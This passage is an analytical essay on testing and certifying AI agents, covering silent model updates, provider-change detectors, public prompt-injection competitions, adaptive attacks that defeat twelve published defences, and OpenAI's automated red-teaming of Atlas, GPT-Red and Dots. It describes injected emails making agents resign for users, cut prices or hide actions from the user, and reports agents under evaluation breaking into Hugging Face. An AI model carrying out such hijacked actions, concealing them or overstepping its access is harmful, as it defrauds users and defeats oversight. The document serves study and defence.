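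Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software one at a time. He has a point, since the compiler bug was an ordinary software defect, but a unit test would have found it only if it ran under the right conditions.

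A similar problem arose the following spring, this time in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026, none of which changed the underlying API. One introduced a bug that made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product all missed it. Another added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Several weeks of testing found no loss of quality, but a broader set of evaluations, run after users complained, found a 3% drop on one of them. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

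It is hard to tell how typical these cases are. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people found the failure later through complaints, audits or manual review. Bajaj alone selected the cases, and the classification treats some types of failure as silent by definition, so the figure can't be used as a rate for the industry.

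### When should a provider have to disclose a change?

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" change or, under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification". Abraham and Bucknall argue that such terms need measurable thresholds and propose three triggers.

A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark results move past a set limit, when it refuses noticeably more or fewer requests in a fixed set of safety tests, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation. A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. The provider must then update its documentation. A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes a part such as a system prompt, filter, tool or routing policy, even if no one has measured an effect. The provider must log the change publicly within a fixed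 period. All the numerical thresholds are illustrative.

The proposal would have helped only partly in the incidents above. The GPT-4o update would probably have set off the drift trigger because its tone changed so much, and users would have received a notice. But a full repeat evaluation depends on the capability trigger, and OpenAI had no pre-release sycophancy test that could have set it off. In Anthropic's case, the traffic change of 29 August looks like a change of routing policy, so a public log would have given customers a date to compare with their complaints. Anthropic introduced the 5 August fault by accident, so it wouldn't have known to log it.

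A log of every component would also be long. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that disclosing every change would overload users, such as a clinician who has the documentation but no time to read it during acute care. They want thresholds to determine which changes each kind of user hears about. This works with the component trigger if the log is for auditors and the shop gets a message only when something relevant to it has changed. Somebody still has to decide what is relevant, and a provider that serves thousands of businesses will not know that one of them depends on the exact wording of a refusal.

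Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers might tune their models to the fixed prompts and let behaviour on other prompts drift. Rotating the prompts or keeping some secret would reduce this problem but not remove it. The triggers also work poorly for open models, which anyone can download and alter. They recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who benchmark models in good faith, because disclosure is of limited use if nobody is allowed to check it.

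### Detecting a change from outside

Until providers disclose more, customers can test for changes themselves. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts, mostly requests for short pieces of code, three to five times each on seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface. Different models broke different requirements. One wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next, which they read as a sign of a silent infrastructure change.

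That reading is weak because answers also varied when the testers repeated the same prompt. If a model failed a prompt 10% of the time on both days, and the testers ran it four times a day, there would be about a 23% chance that the model passed every run on the first day and failed at least once on the second. Testers using 25 prompts should expect a few such reversals. The web interface also hid the model's version and didn't let the testers control randomness.

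Chishti and colleagues recommend a gate that blocks an update until it passes the customer's own tests. This is good advice if the customer chooses when to switch, but once the provider has changed the model, the gate can only stop the agent or send its work to a fallback.

Specialised detectors are much better than small test suites at noticing that a model has changed. As it writes, a model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. To judge whether a difference is real, they shuffle the responses between the periods many times and count how often a difference that large appears by chance.

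The team tested the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a short algebra benchmark, which scored 0.878. The team then monitored 189 real endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. Nobody has confirmed the 37 suspected changes. Of the four providers the team contacted about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

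*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects model changes from output text alone, because only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach return log probabilities. At the lowest randomness setting, a model should always choose its top-ranked token. For a few inputs, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the output varies between them. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two outputs stops appearing.

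If the model has not changed and the two answers are equally likely, three samples will still all agree a quarter of the time, so checking a single input would produce frequent false alarms. The chance of this happening on all five of five inputs is about one in 1,000, so the method uses five inputs with three samples each. It scored 0.9 in laboratory tests. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected a Mistral model to a different one.

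Both methods look for a change that affects every request. A provider that diverts only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the cost. If the provider diverts a share ε of requests, and a diverted request gives itself away with probability q, then an auditor who accepts a chance δ of missing the substitution needs about

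ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries. For δ = 5% the top of the fraction is about 3. With a tenth of requests going to a heavily compressed copy, this comes to 86 queries for a very small model and 30 for a somewhat larger one, where compression left clearer traces. The false-positive floor was about 5%. By the same formula, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's first one did, would take about 375 queries even if every affected answer were recognisable.

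False alarms matter because they may lead to accusations of fraud against honest hosts. *API-TAIL* (2026) works from text alone but requires the auditor to have a copy of the genuine model. It accepts an audit as valid only if the audit flags each honest endpoint at most 10% of the time. At that limit, a customer who checked ten honest hosts would wrongly accuse one on average.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) gets a far lower false-alarm rate by using verifiable computation, in which the provider supplies proof of how it produced a response. It estimates fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 requests and catches a compressed model on at least 1.3% of them. About 230 audited requests would then give a 95% chance of catching a provider that compressed the model for everyone. The false-alarm estimate is extrapolated from experiments on only thousands of honestly served requests, none of which were misjudged.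 A dishonest provider also has little reason to supply the proofs.

Providers can also evade the cheaper tests by recognising the monitoring queries and answering them consistently. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting requests for single-token outputs through one popular gateway, which made tracking them there more expensive, whatever the reason.

A detector shows that something has changed, but not whether the refund agent is now easier to fool. The shop still has to rerun its saved requests, compare the outcomes using the drift statistic D, and send new poisoned invoices. It can't wait for an alarm before running these tests, because if a provider loosened a filter that acts only on suspicious attachments, the model would still answer the letter "x" exactly as before.

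## Public competitions to attack AI agents

The shop can keep its tests current only if somebody keeps inventing new attacks, and its own staff will eventually run out of ideas. Public competitions are one source of new attacks. The organisers put agents online, hide which models run them, and pay strangers to make the agents break their rules.

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a list of rules. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to make it reveal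 another person's records. Automated judges decided whether an attack had worked. Participants who disagreed could appeal, and a person at UK AISI heard the final appeals.

Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was widest for attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, which succeeded 36.8% of the time when indirect and 4.2% when direct. This is a concern for the refund agent, which reads strangers' email and pays out money. However, some of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios, because the organisers used some for direct attacks and others for indirect attacks (Gray Swan, 2025).

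### What a success rate counts

The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The figures differ because the paper divides successes by user sessions rather than attempts, and a participant could presumably make several attempts in one session. The paper doesn't give the number of sessions. If 12.7% is a pooled figure, there were about 490,000 sessions, with an average of three or four attempts each.

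Gray Swan instead divides successes by chats. Its rates range from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B, so no average of them could reach 12.7%. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou puts the rate at one violation in 25 chats, or 4%.

The most alarming figure is the share of scenarios in which a model failed, which is a different unit from the earlier figures. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks that had each already worked on at least one model and replayed them on 19 models. With one try per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, most models failed in nearly all of them, but a single successful attack out of ten counted as a failure. The near-100% result therefore describes a well-prepared attacker, while 3.5% is an average over all participants, including beginners.

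### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

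The overall success rate was 3.2%, this time as a share of all attempts. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. As a share of the 67,634 submissions, the rate would have been 12.8%.

To succeed, an attack generally had to do two things: make the agent take a specified harmful action, and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails. The compromised agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out, and presents an ordinary-looking summary of the rest. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an AI judge scored the reply. (Seven scenarios used only the program, which can't tell whether the reply gave the attack away.)

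The organisers imposed this condition because users tend to read only the final reply, even when a full log exists. A shop clerk who reads "four complaints handled, one refund issued" has no reason to open the log, and so would not discover that the refund went to a thief.

The published rates are also lower than the rates of harmful action, because they count only attacks that the agent's reply concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its replies concealed roughly half of those attacks. Opus 4.5's replies concealed about a quarter, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The shop loses money whether or not the reply conceals the attack, so the rates of harmful action better show how often it would have to rely on a safeguard other than the model, such as a payment limit.

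Results for Opus 4.5 depend heavily on the unit of measurement and the number of tries. The benchmark figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest from Dziemian and colleagues.

| What the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 counts | Result |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the 2026 competition | 0.5% |
| Replays of 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model in it | 2.5% |
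| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt allowed | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, ten attempts allowed | 33.6% |
| Scenarios in the 2026 competition where at least one attack worked | 35% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts allowed | 63% |

A certificate could accurately quote any one of these numbers, but a buyer who saw only the first would view the model very differently from one who saw only the last.

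### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. The developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but they had mostly tested them with fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks with limited resources. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

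Three of the defences, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, add to or reword the model's instructions. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the team got past it every time. The attack success rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

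For seven of the defences, the team compared a fixed attack with an adaptive one on the same 80 agent tasks. The fixed attack was a single standard template. In the adaptive attack, a language model generated a text and revised it based on the agent's response, up to 800 times per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
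|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results should worry anyone who certifies agents. An examiner using the fixed attack would have given all eight versions a perfect score, including the one with no defence. Where the adaptive search succeeded, its first success typically came after 38 to 110 tries, which a thief could easily make.

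More effort by the attacker can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. On Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded less often against Prompt Sandwiching (25%) than against Model Armor (33%), but the adaptive attack succeeded more often against Prompt Sandwiching (100% versus 82%). A buyer relying on the fixed test would have chosen the defense that did worse against the adaptive attack.

PIGuard resisted attacks best of the seven with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. A detector that stops half the shop's legitimate refunds would also lower the attack success rate, and a certificate that reports only attacks would omit those blocked refunds, which the shop needs to know about.

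Nasr and colleagues excluded one family of defences, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Most of the chosen attacks would have failed against these defences, since nothing in a poisoned document can add a step to a plan that already exists. These designs suit only a limited range of tasks. The shop, for example, would have little use for an agent that had to decide on a refund before reading the complaint. But where such a design does fit, an examiner can establish once, from the design, that untrusted material cannot add steps to the plan, and this holds until somebody changes the software. This is a better basis for one-time certification than a list of failed attacks.

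The team also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison slightly favors people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded on 75%. Even so, an examiner who relies only on automated attacks is likely to miss some that people would find.

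The researchers had little to gain from showing that the defences fail. Many of them work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Google sells Model Armor. Sander Schulhoff, one of the main contributors, had written about Prompt Sandwiching as a defence.

### How quickly a test set ages

In mid-2025, most models failed nearly every scenario in Gray Swan's benchmark within ten attack attempts. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an attack success rate close to zero on it even after 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Anthropic then helped Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI build a replacement with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. TechFeed reports that the old benchmark was replaced because Claude models had nearly saturated it, which meant it hardly distinguished between those models.

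On the new benchmark, attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. With one try, the rates were 0.5% and 0.2%. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

Newer models may well be much harder to fool, but developers may also have trained them against the kind of attack in the benchmark. The developers who sponsored the 2025 challenge received its full attack data, and Gray Swan expected them to use it to build their own tests. A good score on a fixed set of attacks is consistent with both explanations, as is the 2.0% for Opus 5. Distinguishing between the explanations requires attacking the new model with material written for it, which is one reason CAISI values competitions.

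Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to publish quarterly updates from further competitions, with new scenarios and the latest models. By 17 August 2026, five months later, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed no results from another round. Gray Swan runs weekly challenges that include indirect injection, but its *Proving Ground* page describes them as practice for larger competitions and a way to build a reputation. The scores for newer Claude models come mainly from Anthropic's reports, which use a benchmark the company helped design.

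Old attacks can still work on a new model. When the organisers replayed their 2,679 attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, 16% succeeded. That is a large improvement on the 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an attacker with a collection of these attacks would still have had more than 400 that worked on the new model from the start.

Attacks that beat more robust models work on less robust ones much more often than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. If the shop moves to a cheaper, less robust model, it should expect attacks that beat the old model to work on the new one, including attacks developed since its last test. Testers should therefore collect attacks that have beaten the strongest models. Replaying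 them is also cheap. The transfer experiments in the 2025 study cost around $1,000.

The transfer figures may be somewhat too high, because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for another. Some attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had beaten, so a single failed replay doesn't show that an agent resists the attack.

### How far can a contest stand in for real attackers?

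Competitors look for whatever the prizes reward. The 2025 challenge rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being first. The top five participants each finished with 924 distinct successes, which equals 44 scenarios times 21 models, so they had probably broken every model in every scenario, and speed decided their order. The rules favoured attacks that a person could reuse quickly in many scenarios. A thief would look for the attack that steals the most money, but the rules gave no extra reward for finding it.

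Dziemian and colleagues also acknowledge that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and that participants chose which models to attack. But they report that most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, that the rates showed no clear link with that number, and that the order of the models stayed largely stable throughout. This is good evidence for the broad ranking, but weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

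Success rates from these competitions can be misleading. In one challenge from the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded against the same model with the PromptGuard detector. The detector is unlikely to have made the agent that much easier to attack. More likely, different people took part, or they had more practice by the time they attacked the defended version.

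The automated judges made mistakes as well. In the 2025 challenge, one participant who had to make an agent write French got it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times, and the judge accepted this. The organisers found several such cases and recommend stronger judges and more testing of the rules beforehand.

A more basic objection is that nobody attacked a real agent in use. The tools were simulated, and in 2026 the participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also switched off the extra filters that some developers apply by default. They acknowledge this and describe their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. That claim is too strong, because a rate averaged over everyone's attempts is a poor guide to the best attacker's success rate, which may be far higher. But they are right that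 their participants knew more than most real attackers would. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in the coding scenarios, which drew on transcripts of real coding sessions, compared with 4.8% in scenarios with simulated or prepared tool responses. The organisers suggest that realism may explain the difference and plan to use more real material.

In an informal contest against one working assistant, by contrast, every attack failed. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a secret (Willison, 2026). About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts. At the 0.5% rate that Opus 4.5 showed in the 2026 competition, about 30 would have succeeded. The newer model, explicit instructions never to reveal the secret, and attackers who knew less about their target could all have contributed to the difference. The contest tested only one assistant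 with one secret, so it provides little evidence about an agent that has to make payments based on what it reads.

Success in a contest doesn't establish that an attack would cause harm in practice. No participant took any money, and neither competition measured how many attacks a real agent receives or how far its permissions would limit the damage. The organisers answer that even a low success rate matters at scale, and that one success can compromise a whole system. Both points are fair, but the shop can't calculate its expected losses from contest results, even if they disprove a claim that a model resists prompt injection.

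Gray Swan has a commercial interest in alarming results, since it sells security services to companies that deploy AI. It also uses its competitions to recruit, and the top ten participants in 2025 won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. The AI developers, by contrast, would rather see their models do well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to pay for the 2025 prizes. Anthropic also proposed the 2026 competition and advised on its design and on the paper, in which its Claude models had some of the lowest rates of successful attacks. Hiding the models' names from participants made favouritism harder, and the involvement of two government institutes is some reassurance. UK AISI and CAISI received the complete data, but outsiders can't check the full results because the organisers published only 95 of the successful attacks, to limit misuse.

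Neither competition required developers to act on failures. In 2026, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open models, and could decide what to fix.

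## ChatGPT Atlas: a developer attacking its own live agent

OpenAI has described how it attacked its own agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser it launched on 21 October 2025. OpenAI built Atlas on Chromium, the open-source engine behind Google's Chrome, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). In agent mode, ChatGPT could read web pages and click and type in the browser as the user would, including on sites where the user was signed in. The shop's owner could ask it to go through the morning's email, check a supplier's website and pay an invoice.

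An ordinary browser treats web pages as untrusted and keeps sites apart, so a malicious page in one tab can't read the bank account open in another. An agent that can read and act in both tabs undermines that separation. Indirect prompt injection could reach the agent through a calendar invitation or a forum post as easily as through an email.

Several researchers soon showed that this worked by manipulating the agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI had expected such attacks. It had done extensive red teaming and trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, but at launch its security chief, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement quoted by Willison. Users could reduce the risk with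 a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without access to their accounts, and a "Watch mode", which made them confirm sensitive actions such as payments.

### How the loop worked

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published on 22 December 2025, describes the company's method. OpenAI had trained a language model to write prompt injections using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. This suits the task because it is often unclear whether an attack has worked until the last step, and an agent may take dozens of steps between reading an email that contains an injection and sending money.

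The automated attacker could test drafts of an attack in a simulator before settling on one. The simulator played out how the Atlas agent would respond and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, from which the attacker could learn why a draft had failed. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again, several times. Outsiders can also revise their attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did, but OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

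In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent comes across the email, treats the instructions as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf, never writing the reply. OpenAI designed its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but doesn't say in its account of the example whether this one asked.

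When the attacker found a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI retrained the agent, concentrating on the attacks it still failed to resist. OpenAI also used the records of successful attacks to identify parts of the harness to improve, such as the monitoring and the safety instructions given to the model. It then released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI could use the same process for attacks seen in real use.

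A new class of attacks found this way prompted the December update. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. This is good evidence for testing after launch, because people had already looked hard for weaknesses and missed these.

### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI's December account doesn't give success rates from before or after the update, the number of attacks the company found, or how long the fix took. The announcement came two months after launch, but without knowing when the attacks were discovered and the update was released, outsiders can't tell whether users were exposed for two days or for most of that time. OpenAI set no public schedule for the tests and no failure rate at which it would switch agent mode off.

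OpenAI also did not report any outside check of the loop, although it had worked with outside testers on an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. It gave CAISI early access to that product in July 2025, and CAISI's experts later red-teamed the released system.

OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned earlier that month that such attacks might never be fully mitigated, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*. The centre advised organisations to reduce the risk and limit the impact.

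Retraining makes successful attacks rarer, but it doesn't reduce the harm when one succeeds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argued that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, and that a system should limit the damage even when the manipulation works. If OpenAI and the British centre are right, a developer has to keep testing for as long as people use the product.

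### From Atlas to Dots

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Atlas browser on 9 August, less than a year after launch, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported. It moved the agent features into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads, multiple tabs and support for account logins among the replacement's features. The retrained model may have kept its resistance to the old attacks, but each of these features changes the harness and needs its own tests. OpenAI also warned users that the discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates.

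OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that the company trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still finishing their tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did. OpenAI had used earlier versions in training every production model since GPT-5.3. Such a tool can find faults both before and after release, which makes the boundary between release testing and continuous testing less clear than it was with Atlas.

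GPT-Red got GPT-5.1 to fail in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. Nine months earlier, people had beaten the automated search used by Nasr and colleagues. The new result is impressive, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tries each side had. The percentages also add up to less than 100, so the people could in principle have broken only scenarios that GPT-Red couldn't. A company that replaced its human testers because of this result might miss attacks that only they would have found.

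GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that price too, and cancel another customer's order. The Atlas loop had relied on attacks carrying over from simulation to the real system, and here they did, though one vending machine is a small sample.

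This time OpenAI published some attack success rates from before and after retraining. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, named after the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a known attack that worked even 5% of the time would be a serious problem for the shop.

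In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists safeguards that include a protected workspace, rules users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. Dots run on the GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in tests based on GPT-Red, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan on external tests of Astra.

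Astra's score doesn't measure how well a complete dot resists attacks. The separate check could stop an attack that had already fooled the model, but an agent that works all day in somebody's accounts also gives attackers more chances. Only attacks on the complete dot can show the net effect.

### Averages and repeated tries

Developers' published results are hard to compare, partly because developers count tries differently. The GPT-5.6 Sol results below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The Claude results are from the system card that Anthropic released in February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat.

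| Model and test | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks | Average over attacks | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | Average over attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect attacks | Average over queries | 0.21% |
| Claude, without safeguards | One try | 17.8% |
| Claude, without safeguards | Up to 200 tries | 78.6% |
| Claude, with safeguards | Up to 200 tries | 57.1% |

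If each try against Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and an 88% chance in 1,000. The same average could also come from a model that failed 21% of the time in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. An attacker who found that scenario would need only a handful of tries.

In some of its jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI used a stricter measure, under which the model passed only if it withstood all of a given number of attacks. This measure would be more useful for prompt injection too.

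Later Claude models have had far lower rates on Gray Swan's newer benchmark. But these figures don't support a ranking of Anthropic against OpenAI, because the attackers, tasks and units all differed.

VentureBeat praised Anthropic for breaking down its results by where the agent worked, the number of tries and whether safeguards were on. It noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not separate its rates by type of agent. As long as each company chooses its own measure, a developer that publishes its result after 200 tries risks looking worse than a competitor that publishes an average, even if its agent is safer. This gives companies a commercial reason not to publish the more informative measure.

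### Inside access and shared blind spots

OpenAI can do things that no outside examiner can. It can read its agent's private reasoning. It used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest post-training runs, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. When it finds a weakness, it can retrain the model and send the new version to every user without asking anyone. An examiner can refuse or withdraw a certificate but must wait for the developer to repair the agent.

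OpenAI also decides what to test, whether the results are good enough and what to tell the public. It has good reasons, including its reputation, to find attacks before criminals do, but much less reason to publish a weakness it found and could not fix.

Another problem is that OpenAI makes both the attacker and the target. If its models share a gap in their knowledge, the attacker may never try the attacks that the agent hasn't learned to resist. GPT-Red's falling success rate is also partly the intended result of training against it. OpenAI measured the rates in environments it had kept out of training, so the improvement isn't just memory of particular scenarios, but an attacker with a quite different style might do better. Astra's fixed jailbreak tests were more convincing on this point, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.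 Outside testers are still needed because they don't share the company's assumptions about where to look.

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red teaming can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic" without clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. The automated attacker found more than obvious failures, since some of its attacks unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps. But Eriksen is right about the need for limits, because they hold whether or not GPT-Red has tried a particular wording, as the cap on refunds at the shop's payment server does.

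### When the testing does damage

Testing can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then introduced strict controls for training and evaluation, and paused any work that did not meet them until it complied. Astra's system card also says that all internal use of Astra with tools is monitored, and that the monitoring alerts staff who can stop the work.

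In November the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued guidance on the problem, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). ASD asks organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to limit those permissions, and to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. It also asks them to rehearse an emergency shutdown and make sure that operators can isolate the system. ASD warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards, which is sensible because a test may be meant to find out whether those safeguards fail.

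The guidance covers tests of cyber capabilities in dedicated environments and explicitly excludes production systems. Attacks on a live agent need precautions too, because a successful attack can have real effects. OpenAI doesn't say whether the order that GPT-Red cancelled at the vending machine belonged to a real customer. When the shop sends poisoned invoices to its live refund agent, it should use test accounts and a card it controls, so that any refund the agent pays by mistake comes back to the shop.

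## Diesel cars and AI models that behave differently under test

Every test of the refund agent depends on the agent treating a tester's invoice as it would treat a thief's. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. They were sold in the United States from 2008 to 2015, and they met the pollution limits in the laboratory but emitted many times the allowed amount on the road. Regulators had approved them for sale.

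### How the cars passed

Every vehicle sold in the US needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB. To get one, a manufacturer tested a sample car on rollers in a laboratory. A driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust. The limit for these cars was 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help form smog.

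Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. That is 2.8 grams per mile, more than twice the 1.25 grams that EPA allowed diesel cars in the mid-1990s. Cars with 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the limit. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that the first official notice covered about 482,000 cars. The US total later reached about 590,000, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

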